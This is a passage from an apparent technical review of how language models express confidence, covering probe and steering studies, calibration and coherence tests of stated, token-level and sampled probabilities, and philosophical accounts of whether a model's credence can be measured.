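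Miao and Ungar therefore ran stronger tests. When they removed from the activations ten directions that predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they removed ten directions for confidence instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation between the two sets of directions in any layer was 0.40. Information about accuracy and information about confidence thus overlap somewhat but are mostly separate.

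They also compared a prompt that asked only for a confidence with one that asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. For this comparison, they instead calculated the confidence direction as the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, and the accuracy direction as the difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

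They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that working on a problem disrupts the model's self-assessment. But the joint prompt they print puts the request for a rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, when the model had been told to solve the problem but hadn't started. The instruction alone must have changed the cosine, so we can't learn much from this result about the confidence a model states after reasoning.

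Steering along the confidence direction changed the stated confidence. On mathematics problems, it moved Mistral 7B's average from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. This reduced the ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5.

The researchers conclude that the models have the information but fail to express it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The researchers trained a probe on a record of the model's right and wrong answers, then steered the model to write the probe's well-calibrated numbers.

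### Whether the two findings fit together

The two papers seem to disagree. One finds that stated confidence draws on an evaluation of the answer, and the other finds that it is largely detached from the model's information about accuracy. But in the Google DeepMind experiments, the model rated a particular answer, and its confidence depended on activations computed after that answer, whereas Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its chances before it had an answer to evaluate. They also took their main measurements from a small base model, while the Google DeepMind experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a larger, post-trained model.

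Both findings could hold if the model's state after the answer strongly affects the stated confidence but contains only modest information about whether the answer is correct. An AUROC of 0.71 is compatible with that. A proper test would measure the directions for accuracy and stated confidence just after the answer, in the same model. A later study comes close to this.

### Predicting correctness and predicting commitment

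Kumaran (2026), who also led the Google DeepMind paper, asks in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness at all. He borrowed the design from animal experiments. A rat chooses left or right according to a smell, then decides how long to wait for a reward it gets only if it chose correctly.

In the first phase of the experiment, a model answers a question. In a separate call, it is given the question and its answer and states a confidence, either as one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. The prompts in this phase don't mention abstaining. In the second phase, the model is given the question and its answer again, but not its stated confidence, and must either give the answer to a user or abstain. The standard prompt tells the model to be cautious and warns that some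 questions have no correct option.

Kumaran tested four models that answered without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. Each answered a four-option version of SimpleQA and the ten-option MMLU-Pro. He also recorded the token probability of the chosen option, after flattening the distribution with a temperature he fitted on other questions.

He then calculated two AUROCs for each signal. The first, which is the usual one, measures how well the signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The second measures how well it separates the answers the model later committed to from those it withheld. He subtracts the first from the second and calls the result the decision–truth gap.

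| Signal from the first phase | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstaining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.82 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.50 to 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.88 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.84 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

Stated confidence usually predicted the later decision to answer or abstain much better than it predicted correctness. Token probability showed no consistent gap, although there were clear gaps of 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The contrast between the two measures remained when Kumaran removed the cautionary wording from the second prompt, a change that cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

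Over the eight combinations, the stated confidence labels average 0.59 for predicting correctness and 0.74 for predicting abstention, while token probability averages 0.71 and 0.73. The two signals were therefore about equally good at predicting whether the model would abstain. Stated confidence has the larger gap between its two averages mainly because it was worse at predicting whether the answer was right.

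### The threshold account

Stated confidence can predict whether a model abstains better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only a poor estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%, for example, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran recognises this and sets out two accounts. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when it falls below a threshold. In the second, stated confidence also contains a separate component that reflects readiness to commit to an answer and is unrelated to correctness.

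To choose between the two accounts, he fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability and kept the residuals. If the line predicts 80% for an answer and the model states 90%, the residual is +10 points. He argues that under the first account the residuals are only noise and should predict neither the decision nor correctness, whereas under the second they should predict only the decision.

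The label residuals predicted abstaining in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64 (range 0.54 to 0.77). They predicted correctness only about as well as chance, with a median of 0.49 (range 0.40 to 0.58). Kumaran also ran the reverse analysis, removing from token probability whatever it shared with the stated labels. The remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstaining (0.63).

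He takes this as support for the second account, but the first account predicts the same pattern, because a decision based on a noisy score also depends on the noise. Suppose two answers have the same token probability, from which the line predicts a stated confidence of 70%. For reasons unrelated to the truth, the model states 80% for one and 50% for the other. With a threshold of 60%, it commits to the first answer and withholds the second. The residuals, +10 and −20, predict the decision perfectly and are unrelated to correctness, even though the model has no separate readiness to commit.

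For this to explain the results, the same noise would have to affect two separate calls, because the model never saw its stated confidence when it decided whether to abstain. That is plausible because both calls contained the same question and answer, and these models used greedy decoding, so a model that overrated an answer in one call could easily overrate it in the other. The residuals are evidence against the stated labels containing much information about correctness beyond token probability. They show that some other factor influences both stated confidence and abstaining. It could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken judgment of whether the answer is right.

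### Activations after the answer

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, the AUROC was 0.68 for abstaining and 0.53 for correctness. The cosine between the directions for the decision and for correctness was −0.01 in Gemma 4 and −0.025 in Gemma 3.

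These cosines fit the idea that the state after the answer strongly influences what the model does next but contains only modest information about accuracy. The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising than it looks, though, because the network itself computes the decision from the same question and answer, whereas correctness depends on facts it may not have learned.

Steering experiments gave causal evidence that the information behind Gemma 4's stated confidence affects whether it abstains. Kumaran took the direction that separates high from low stated confidence, removed the part it shares with the corresponding direction for token probability, and added the rest to the activations where the model decides whether to abstain. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model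 rarely abstained anyway. Steering with the part specific to token probability also changed the abstention rate, so the decision seems to depend on both kinds of information.

Stated confidence showed the same gap in four models that reasoned before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. The gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 0.16. But the contrast with token probability, which is less informative after reasoning, is less clear in these models. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure both.

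### A probe on a forecasting model

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain a better probability than the one it states. The researchers studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers trained with rewards to answer questions about future events from news articles. They trained a probe that combined activations from many tokens in the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the forecast would be right.

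On 3,020 forecasts, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The model was overconfident at the top of the scale, where forecasts it put at about 93% were right 70% of the time and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. But the probe was no better at telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758 for the stated probabilities.

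Rescaling the stated probabilities might therefore have brought much of the same benefit without needing access to the activations. In a separate test on mathematics, with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the rescaled stated probabilities had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe had a higher AUROC (0.929 against 0.865 for the best of the other methods).

Probes helped more with two general-purpose models. On forecasting questions, they reduced the ECE from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air, and raised the AUROC by about 0.1 for both. When Sarfati and colleagues left out replies whose reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability, the improvement in AUROC remained clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

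They also forced a larger version of the forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, to answer at once without reasoning. Its stated confidence was almost the same as when it reasoned first, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions, and its answer was the same on 67% of questions. Most of the variation in its confidence therefore seems to come from the question and the articles, not from the reasoning it writes.

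The written reasoning can also leave out evidence that affects the stated probability. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. In tests of removing real articles and adding misleading ones, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time.

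This shows that the probe and the stated probability respond to some of the same evidence, but not that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers train such a probe on outcomes, so it will pick up anything in the activations that helps predict them. For example, the forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% otherwise. A probe could do fairly well just by detecting signs that an article mentioned the answer, whether or not those signs affected the model's stated probability.

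The same problem affects the accuracy probe of Miao and Ungar, which could have learned to recognise difficult types of problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that its probes could read both correctness and stated confidence at tokens where steering did not change the confidence the model then stated. So to show that a model draws on the information a probe has found, researchers would need to change that information in the activations and check that the stated probability changes with it.

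## Which of the three probabilities is most coherent

Researchers test a channel's coherence by checking whether its probabilities for several related claims follow the rules of probability. Some channels pass some of these tests whatever the model does, so the tests may not be a fair way to choose between the channels.

### Coherence that comes free

Suppose a researcher asks a model which of three labels fits a text. The token probabilities of the three labels add up to 1 once she rescales them, and the answer frequencies add up to 1 because each sample counts towards exactly one answer. The stated probabilities also add up to 1 if the prompt tells the model to make them do so and the model adds correctly. These sums are therefore not evidence that the model judges the labels consistently.

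Confidences that a model states separately aren't guaranteed to be coherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters answer 1,500 SimpleQA questions 16 times each. They grouped the answers to each question by meaning and measured the confidence in each distinct answer. At most one answer can be right, so the confidences shouldn't total more than 1. The total of the stated confidences differed from 1 by 5.055 on average, and the P(True) total by 4.132, which means typical totals of about 6 and 5. The answer frequencies necessarily totalled 1, because they were shares of a single set of samples.

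Only a comparison across prompts can test the coherence of all three kinds of probability: stated, token-level and sampled. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.80 for "Is p true?" and 0.35 for "Is p false?", asked in a separate conversation. These add up to 1.15 instead of 1, whichever kind of probability they are. Softmax doesn't prevent this because it normalizes token probabilities for one prompt at a time.

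Joy (2026) shows in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* that a model's probabilities can automatically add up to 1 within each question and still be inconsistent across questions. He tested Jev and Laya, two models that return a probability for each option instead of text, on 2,500 questions and requests. Each model sorted the same texts into broad categories and, separately, into narrow labels. A broad category's probability should equal the total for its narrow labels, but the total variation distance between the broad-category probabilities and those totals was 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev and 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya, depending on the dataset.

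Such a mismatch doesn't show which set of probabilities to trust. When Joy recalculated the narrow categories' probabilities by going through the broad categories, accuracy on one dataset fell by 22.9 percentage points for Jev and rose by 21.3 for Laya.

### Extreme answers

A model that always gives "Yes" a probability of 1 for a claim and 0 for its negation is perfectly coherent on this test, but if it is right about only 60% of the claims, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. A model that gives 0.5 to everything also passes, but it gives the user no information. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a three-label version, in which a model that gives each label 1/3 and each negation 2/3 would satisfy every rule the paper checks.

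Post-training can therefore raise coherence by pushing answers towards 0 and 1. For example, if the two answers are 0.80 and 0.35, sharpening both distributions with a temperature of 0.2 changes them to 0.999 and 0.043. Their total falls from 1.15 to 1.04, although the model has learned nothing about the claim. This works only when the two answers lie on opposite sides of 0.5. If they start at 0.80 and 0.55, the same sharpening gives 0.999 and 0.73, and the total rises from 1.35 to 1.73. A sharpened model therefore tends to produce many nearly perfect pairs and a few large contradictions.

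### A claim and its negation

Li and colleagues compared the token-level and stated probabilities of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same questions, with reasoning switched off. They used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions with passages from the studies. Each item had three possible labels. For the sentence pairs, the labels were that the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For every label, the researchers asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and, separately, "Is it true that the label is not X?", which made 480 pairs of questions. In one run they read the probability of "yes" at the first token, rescaled so that "yes" and "no" added up to 1, and in another they had the model state its probabilities instead.

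| | First-token probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 from 1 | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 4 | 47 |

The stated probabilities were much more coherent, partly because so many of them were extreme. Of all the stated probabilities, 70% were either 0.95 or 0.05, which add up to 1. The model was perfectly coherent when it gave one of these values for a claim and the other for its negation, but when it gave 0.95 for both, the sum was 0.9 too high.

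The first-token probabilities were about as incoherent where the model was most confident (0.272) as where it was least confident (0.296). For "entailment", the probability of "yes" averaged 0.11 when the model was asked whether the label applied and only 0.42 when it was asked whether the label didn't apply, so the model rejected the label without accepting its negation. Replacing "not X" with "either Y or Z", which means the same when there are three labels, made the mismatch slightly worse, so the word "not" is probably not the main cause.

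When Li and colleagues asked the same model to choose one of the three labels, rescaling made the token probabilities add up to 1. They also asked about each label separately, which left the total unconstrained, and the three "yes" probabilities added up to 0.71 on average.

They didn't sample answers, but the model had to reply in one word, and "yes" and "no" together typically held about 97% of the probability. With many samples at temperature 1, the answer frequencies would therefore approach the first-token probabilities and be about equally incoherent. A small sample would look less coherent because of chance. Even if a model gave exactly 0.5 to both a claim and its negation, the sum of the two "yes" frequencies would differ from 1 by about 0.18 on average with ten samples of each.

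The evidence that stated probabilities are the most coherent comes from one model and one wording of each question. Li and colleagues did not test rewordings that kept a question's meaning, so some of the incoherence may come from the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

### All three channels on two-step questions

No study seems to have directly measured all three probabilities for both a claim and its negation. Matta and colleagues come closest, with tests on stated confidence, P(True) and answer frequency, though P(True) isn't the token probability of the answer itself. They used questions with two steps, such as "In which country was the director of this film born?" By the product rule, a model that is 0.8 sure who the director is, and 0.9 sure of the birthplace given that director, should be 0.72 sure that both are right.

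| | Stated confidence | P(True) | Answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Calibration error on SimpleQA (lower is better) | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC on SimpleQA | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

Stated confidence was the most coherent by this test but the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues attribute its small gap to the stated values being nearly all close to 1, since 1 × 1 = 1 whatever the question.

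They also gave the model the correct answer to the first step and asked only the second. On 31% of questions, the model's most common answer was then less frequent than its most common answer to the full question. They count this as incoherence because the second task is easier. But a coherent person could do the same. Suppose she is 90% sure, wrongly, that the director is Smith, whom she knows to be Irish. She gives the other 10% to Jones, who she thinks is equally likely to be French or Belgian. She is then 90% sure of "Ireland". When someone tells her that the director is Jones, her highest confidence in any country drops to 50%.

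The test of the product rule has the same flaw. Matta and colleagues multiply probabilities only along the correct path. In this example that gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which they compare with her 0.9. The figures of 31% and 0.257 therefore overstate the incoherence of answer frequencies by an unknown amount. The evidence that stated probabilities obey the rules best across prompts is weak, and much of their advantage comes from extreme numbers.

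### Does averaging help?

The expected stated probability removes any incoherence caused only by randomly sampling a number. Freedman and Toni compared it with three other ways of getting a probability from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The first averaged the probabilities stated in five replies. The second did the same after asking the model to think step by step. In the third, the model wrote and scored arguments for and against the claim, and a formula combined the scores.

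The claims were about unsettled questions, such as whether left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. The first two columns of figures show how often the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110%, so lower is better. The last two show how often a more specific version of a claim got a lower probability than the original, as it should.

| | Negation failures, GPT-4o mini | Negation failures, GPT-4o | Specific claim lower, GPT-4o mini | Specific claim lower, GPT-4o |
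|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five replies | 52.9% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| The same, step by step | 52.9% | 56.0% | 61.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.2% | 61.0% | 69.2% | 62.0% |
| Expected stated probability | 54.9% | 58.0% | 71.2% | 76.0% |

On negation, there was no clear difference between the expected stated probability and the average of five replies. The expected stated probability did slightly better when every miss above 5 points was counted. When only misses above 15 points were counted, the two were level for GPT-4o mini, but the expected stated probability missed more often for GPT-4o (52% against 46%). The GPT-4o figures come from 100 claims, so each has a standard error of about 5 points.

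The improvement on specific claims may come partly from ties. Freedman and Toni count equal probabilities as a failure, and models tend to give round numbers, so a claim and its narrower version can easily both get 70%. A weighted average almost never produces an exact tie. Even breaking ties at random would raise the score.

Averaging can't help if the average is incoherent, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, suggest why it might be. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold weather on a random day in England. They then combined the stated probabilities in ways that should give zero, such as the probability of A, plus the probability of B without A, minus the probability of "A or B".

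Combinations that added as many terms as they subtracted came out near zero, while those with extra added terms came out too high, as they do for people. The larger models deviated less. Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment in which people imagine *N* cases and combine what they find with a prior belief centred on 0.5. If *θ* is the underlying probability and β the strength of the prior, the average judgment is

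$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With *N* = 8 and β = 1, the average judgment is 0.8*θ* + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B without A, and 0.7 for "A or B", which are coherent because the first two add up to the third. The judgments will average 0.34, 0.42 and 0.66. The first two now add up to 0.76, which is 0.10 more than the third. Averaging more replies would measure this gap more precisely but wouldn't shrink it.

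A test of negation would not detect this bias. For example, a claim with an underlying probability of 0.3 gets 0.34 and its negation gets 0.66, which still add up to 1. A model can therefore do well on negation and still give too much total probability to a set of three or more exclusive outcomes.

Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times at temperature 1, and the replies varied most for questions whose average reply was near 0.5. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for the theory, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't vary much if their average is close to 0 or 1.

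*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) separates noise from bias by averaging 80 replies per question from three small models. If a model is equally likely to state 0.2 or 0.8 for a claim, and likewise for its opposite, the averages add up to 1, but the sum of two single replies misses 1 by 0.3 on average. When the prompt included evidence about the claim, the sums for Llama 3.2 3B missed 1 by 0.184 with single replies and still missed by 0.168 with averages. For Qwen3-4B, also with evidence, all 80 replies to each question were identical, so averaging changed nothing.

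A pull towards 0.5 can't be the whole explanation either. In a simulation of agents exchanging opinions, Qwen3-4B's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to 1.18 on average. When Imel and Qi put a source text back into the prompt, the total fell to 0.89, so the model wasn't simply agreeing with whatever claim it saw.

One can also impose coherence afterwards by averaging the probability of a claim with 1 minus the probability of its opposite. Probabilities of 0.80 for the claim and 0.35 for its opposite then become 0.725 and 0.275. This lowers the Brier score, averaged over the two wordings, by a quarter of the squared mismatch (0.15²/4, or about 0.0056), whether or not the claim is true. But if the claim is true, the original 0.80 was a better forecast for it than the corrected 0.725.

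### Betting against a model

Comparing a claim with its negation tests one rule at a time. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test all the rules that connect a set of claims by treating each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If a claim is priced at $0.80 and its negation at $0.35, a bettor can sell one ticket on each for $1.15 in total. She will have to pay out $1 on exactly one of them, so she keeps $0.15 whether or not the claim is true. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. She has staked $1 on each ticket, so her profit is $0.075 per dollar staked. Andrews and Sarkar compute the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked over all possible combinations of bets, which is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

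They asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, given its last 60 returns. They asked each of the 14 questions in a separate conversation. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. If the only inconsistency were between the probabilities of a claim and its negation, the two would add up to a total about 0.004 away from 1 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.4 away for Mistral Small 3.2.

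GPT-OSS-120B's remaining errors weren't mainly noise. At temperature 1, 95% of its answers were identical in all five passes, so averaging the passes helped little. Some of the errors may have come from miscounting. In one of its least coherent sets of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they total 0.7833. All three are multiples of 1/60 (24/60, 23/60 and 49/60), so the model had probably counted past days in each range and miscounted.

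The effects of changing the prompt partly fit this explanation. Incoherence fell when Andrews and Sarkar supplied the counts. It rose sharply when they told the model to count the days itself and then use its judgment, and when they added a news headline about the company. Irrelevant notes could raise it tenfold. The largest increases came from a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" and from one expressing optimism, but even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" raised it significantly.

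Asking all 14 questions in one prompt cut the profit to almost what rounding alone would produce. The model could make each number fit the others, much as GPT-4o did when it wrote a balanced list of 20 draws. Coherence within a single reply is therefore poor evidence that the model would give matching numbers in separate conversations.

Across the 15 models, those with more coherent stated probabilities also tended to have more accurate ones (rank correlation 0.91), although Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. This correlation compares different models, so it doesn't imply that the most coherent of a single model's three probabilities is also the most accurate. In the Qwen model that Matta and colleagues tested, stated confidence came closest to satisfying the product rule, but answer frequency was much better at identifying correct answers.

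## Which of the three should count as the model's credence

A model's credence is its degree of belief in a proposition. Coherence tests can't settle which of the three probabilities is the model's credence, because beliefs can be incoherent. A person who is 80% sure of a claim and 35% sure of its negation has made a mistake, since the two should add up to 100%, but she still has both credences. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) treats the rules of probability as a standard that credences ought to meet, not as part of what a credence is.

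Calibration can't show which of the three is the model's credence either, because a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person, as Lin and colleagues pointed out. Keeling and Street cite this remark as a sign that researchers mean it literally when they say a model is "70% confident". Many researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and a stated number can be honest only if the model has some uncertainty for it to match.

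### Measuring belief by assent

Token probabilities belong to words, whereas credences belong to propositions, which are closer to whole sentences. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?", where *p* is any proposition, and reading the probability that it agrees. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection. The simplest version would use only the probability of "Yes", but a model can also agree by writing "yeah" or "I couldn't agree more". So they add up the probabilities of all the replies that express agreement (the assent sequences, *A*), and do the same for replies that express disagreement (the dissent sequences, *D*). With *Q* standing for the question about *p*, the two totals are

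$$as(p) = \sum_{a \in A} P(a \mid Q) \qquad ds(p) = \sum_{d \in D} P(d \mid Q)$$

A model may also avoid the question, for example by replying that it can't discuss such matters. These evasions would make *as(p)* too low as a measure of belief. The credence is therefore the share of assent among the replies that take a side:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.45 to "Yes", 0.15 to other ways of agreeing, 0.20 to ways of disagreeing and 0.20 to evasions. Then *as(p)* is 0.60 and *ds(p)* is 0.20, so the credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. Counting only "Yes" would give 0.45, and counting all assent without rescaling would give 0.60.

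This account is attractive because it applies to any proposition and uses only the model's output distribution. It also fits the intuition that a model more confident in *p* should be more likely to answer yes. Hofweber and colleagues limit it to what they call revealed belief. The account would fail for a model that had learned to lie, because the model's answers would contradict its beliefs.

The formula gives a number for any language model, but that number measures strength of belief only if the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models generally don't. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it hasn't. A state that isn't supposed to be true is not a belief, even if it represents the world.

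Hofweber and colleagues argue that the internal states of a base model have the function of helping to predict text. A false picture of the world would fulfill that function if it predicted the text best. Post-training can change the function. When raters reward truthful replies, training selects internal states partly for contributing to truthfulness, and those states can then become beliefs. Training on text chosen for being true might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge one weakness in this argument, that raters can reward only what they themselves believe to be true.

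### Three problems for the assent measure

Keeling and Street call the same formula the Normalised Bridge Principle and reject it. The formula leaves out evasions because they express no attitude to the proposition, but it also leaves out "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do express one. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to "Probably", 0.09 to "Yes" and 0.01 to "No". The formula puts its credence at 0.09/0.10, or 0.90, using only a tenth of the probability, while the other nine tenths suggest a lower credence. Hedges are hard to include because a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" involve two scales, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to merge them into one number.

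Hofweber and colleagues exclude phrases such as "I am sure that *p*" so that they can check whether a model writes "I am certain" only when its credence is high. The check would be partly circular if the phrase had helped determine the credence. That is a good reason not to count certainty phrases as extra assent, but it doesn't explain why a tenth of a model's output should outweigh the hedges in the rest. A researcher could require a plain yes or no, but Hofweber and colleagues note that this changes the text the model is continuing and so may change the probabilities.

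Another problem, which Keeling and Street point out, is that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can get different probabilities, so any rule that uses one question picks it arbitrarily. When a model rejects both a claim and its negation, as Li, He and Li's Qwen model often did, Hofweber and colleagues' account attributes the mismatch to a failure of the model's rationality, not to a flaw in the definition of credence. This answer works less well for two wordings of the same claim, because the model would then have two credences in one proposition at once. Averaging over many wordings would produce a single figure, but Keeling and Street say that this would need its own justification.

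Post-training raises the hardest problem. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes *p* 70% likely, and its developers reward right answers. The best policy is to answer "Yes" every time, and the earlier sharpening calculation shows how training moves the probability of "Yes" towards 1. Under the Minimal Assent Connection, the model is then nearly certain of *p*, even though it may still write "70%" when asked for a number. If the model has become certain and the stated number is wrong, as a defender could argue, then the same training would make a model certain of every claim it had found slightly more likely than not.

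The account's formula is also least reliable for many of the models it is meant to cover. Base models tend to be well calibrated when they answer directly, but most of them have no beliefs by Hofweber and colleagues' standard. The training that might give a model beliefs often also pushes its answers towards certainty.

### Counting answers

For a yes-or-no question, counting sampled answers gives nearly the same result as reading the token probabilities. If the model in the first example replied 100 times at temperature 1, with no truncation and no reasoning, about 60 replies would agree, 20 would disagree and 20 would evade. The share of agreement among the 80 that took a side would again be about 0.75.

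Counting sampled answers is more useful for open questions, because the researcher doesn't have to propose an answer. Keeling and Street describe a model that names David Fincher as the director in 95 of 100 trials, which might suggest a confidence of about 95%. Another model names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, which suggests a confidence in Fincher of only about 40%. Grouping the replies by meaning lets the researcher identify the propositions they express without a list of assent phrases. Fresh samples also reflect any doubt that arises while the model reasons.

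The user's temperature and truncation settings change how often a model gives each answer, but the model's credences, if it has any, are presumably in its weights. Keeling and Street think that sampling at the training temperature with top-p set to 1 can answer this objection, because these settings preserve the distribution the model learned.

They find no mechanism in the procedure to explain why a credence of 0.7 in an answer should lead a model to give that answer 70% of the time. A person who was 70% sure that Fincher directed the film, and who wanted to be right, would name him every time someone asked.

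Training with log loss pushes a base model to match frequencies, which is how Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models are calibrated. But this explanation doesn't require the model to have beliefs, since it could match the frequencies by learning how texts of this kind continue. The push to match frequencies is also weaker in the models people actually consult, because they are trained further with rewards for right answers, which favour giving the same answer every time.

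Keeling and Street think that counting sampled answers could indicate a model's credences under the right settings if someone explained the mechanism, but they find it "at best unclear" how to infer credences from output probabilities. This difference in treatment is hard to defend for one-word answers, because the two measures then converge and the problems with hedges and wording affect both.

### Stated numbers

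A stated probability can express uncertainty even if the model always gives its best answer. The model can answer "Yes" every time and still write "70%". The stated probability is also directly about the proposition.

On one philosophical view, to be 70% confident of something is to think that the evidence makes it 70% probable. A model's sincere "70%" would then express the credence itself, so its stated probability would be the ideal evidence of its credence. Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends this view of credences in general against a well-known kind of counterexample. For example, a doctor might know that a scan either strongly supports a diagnosis or strongly counts against it, but not know which. She may be about 50% confident of the diagnosis, although she doesn't think its probability on the evidence is close to 50%. Hofweber and colleagues reject the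 view. They hold that a 99% credence that Paris is in France is a very strong belief about Paris, not a belief about a probability.

Keeling and Street first object that the software draws stated numbers at random, so even if a model has a credence, whether a particular reply reports it depends on chance. They allow that if 95% were the most common of 100 stated numbers, and nearly all the others lay between 93% and 97%, one could plausibly infer that the model was about 95% sure. They suggest that human reports vary around a credence in a similar way. The expected stated probability estimates the centre of such a cluster without sampling.

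Randomness therefore seems the smaller problem. Imel and Qi found a model that stated the same number in all 80 replies to a question, but this consistency doesn't show that the number measures a belief. Keeling and Street decline to treat a model's reports as evidence that it has credences, because training teaches models to imitate human language, including how people talk about confidence. Training a model to state calibrated numbers doesn't remove this worry. When Guo and colleagues did so, the output distribution changed mostly at the point where the model wrote its confidence.

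A defender of stated probabilities can reply that people also learn from others how to express confidence, and that we take their numbers seriously when their behavior fits those numbers. If a man says he is 90% sure of a result but turns down an even-money bet on it, we either doubt that he meant it or look for an explanation, such as a dislike of gambling.

### Credence as what explains choices

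Some philosophers and economists hold that fit with behaviour alone determines an agent's credence. Decision theory explains an action by combining a credence, which measures how likely each outcome is, with a utility, which measures how good or bad it would be. Keeling and Street distinguish two views of credence. Mentalists take it to be a real psychological state that helps cause the action. Behaviourists take it to be a quantity that an observer derives from the agent's choices, provided the choices are consistent enough.

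Interpretationism is a related position. In Goldstein and Lederman's version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, any of the three probabilities counts as the model's credence only if it helps predict what the model does.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on stated probabilities. They gave four models 200 cases from each of four medical tasks. In one conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The test has two requirements, and neither depends on how the model weighs different kinds of mistake.

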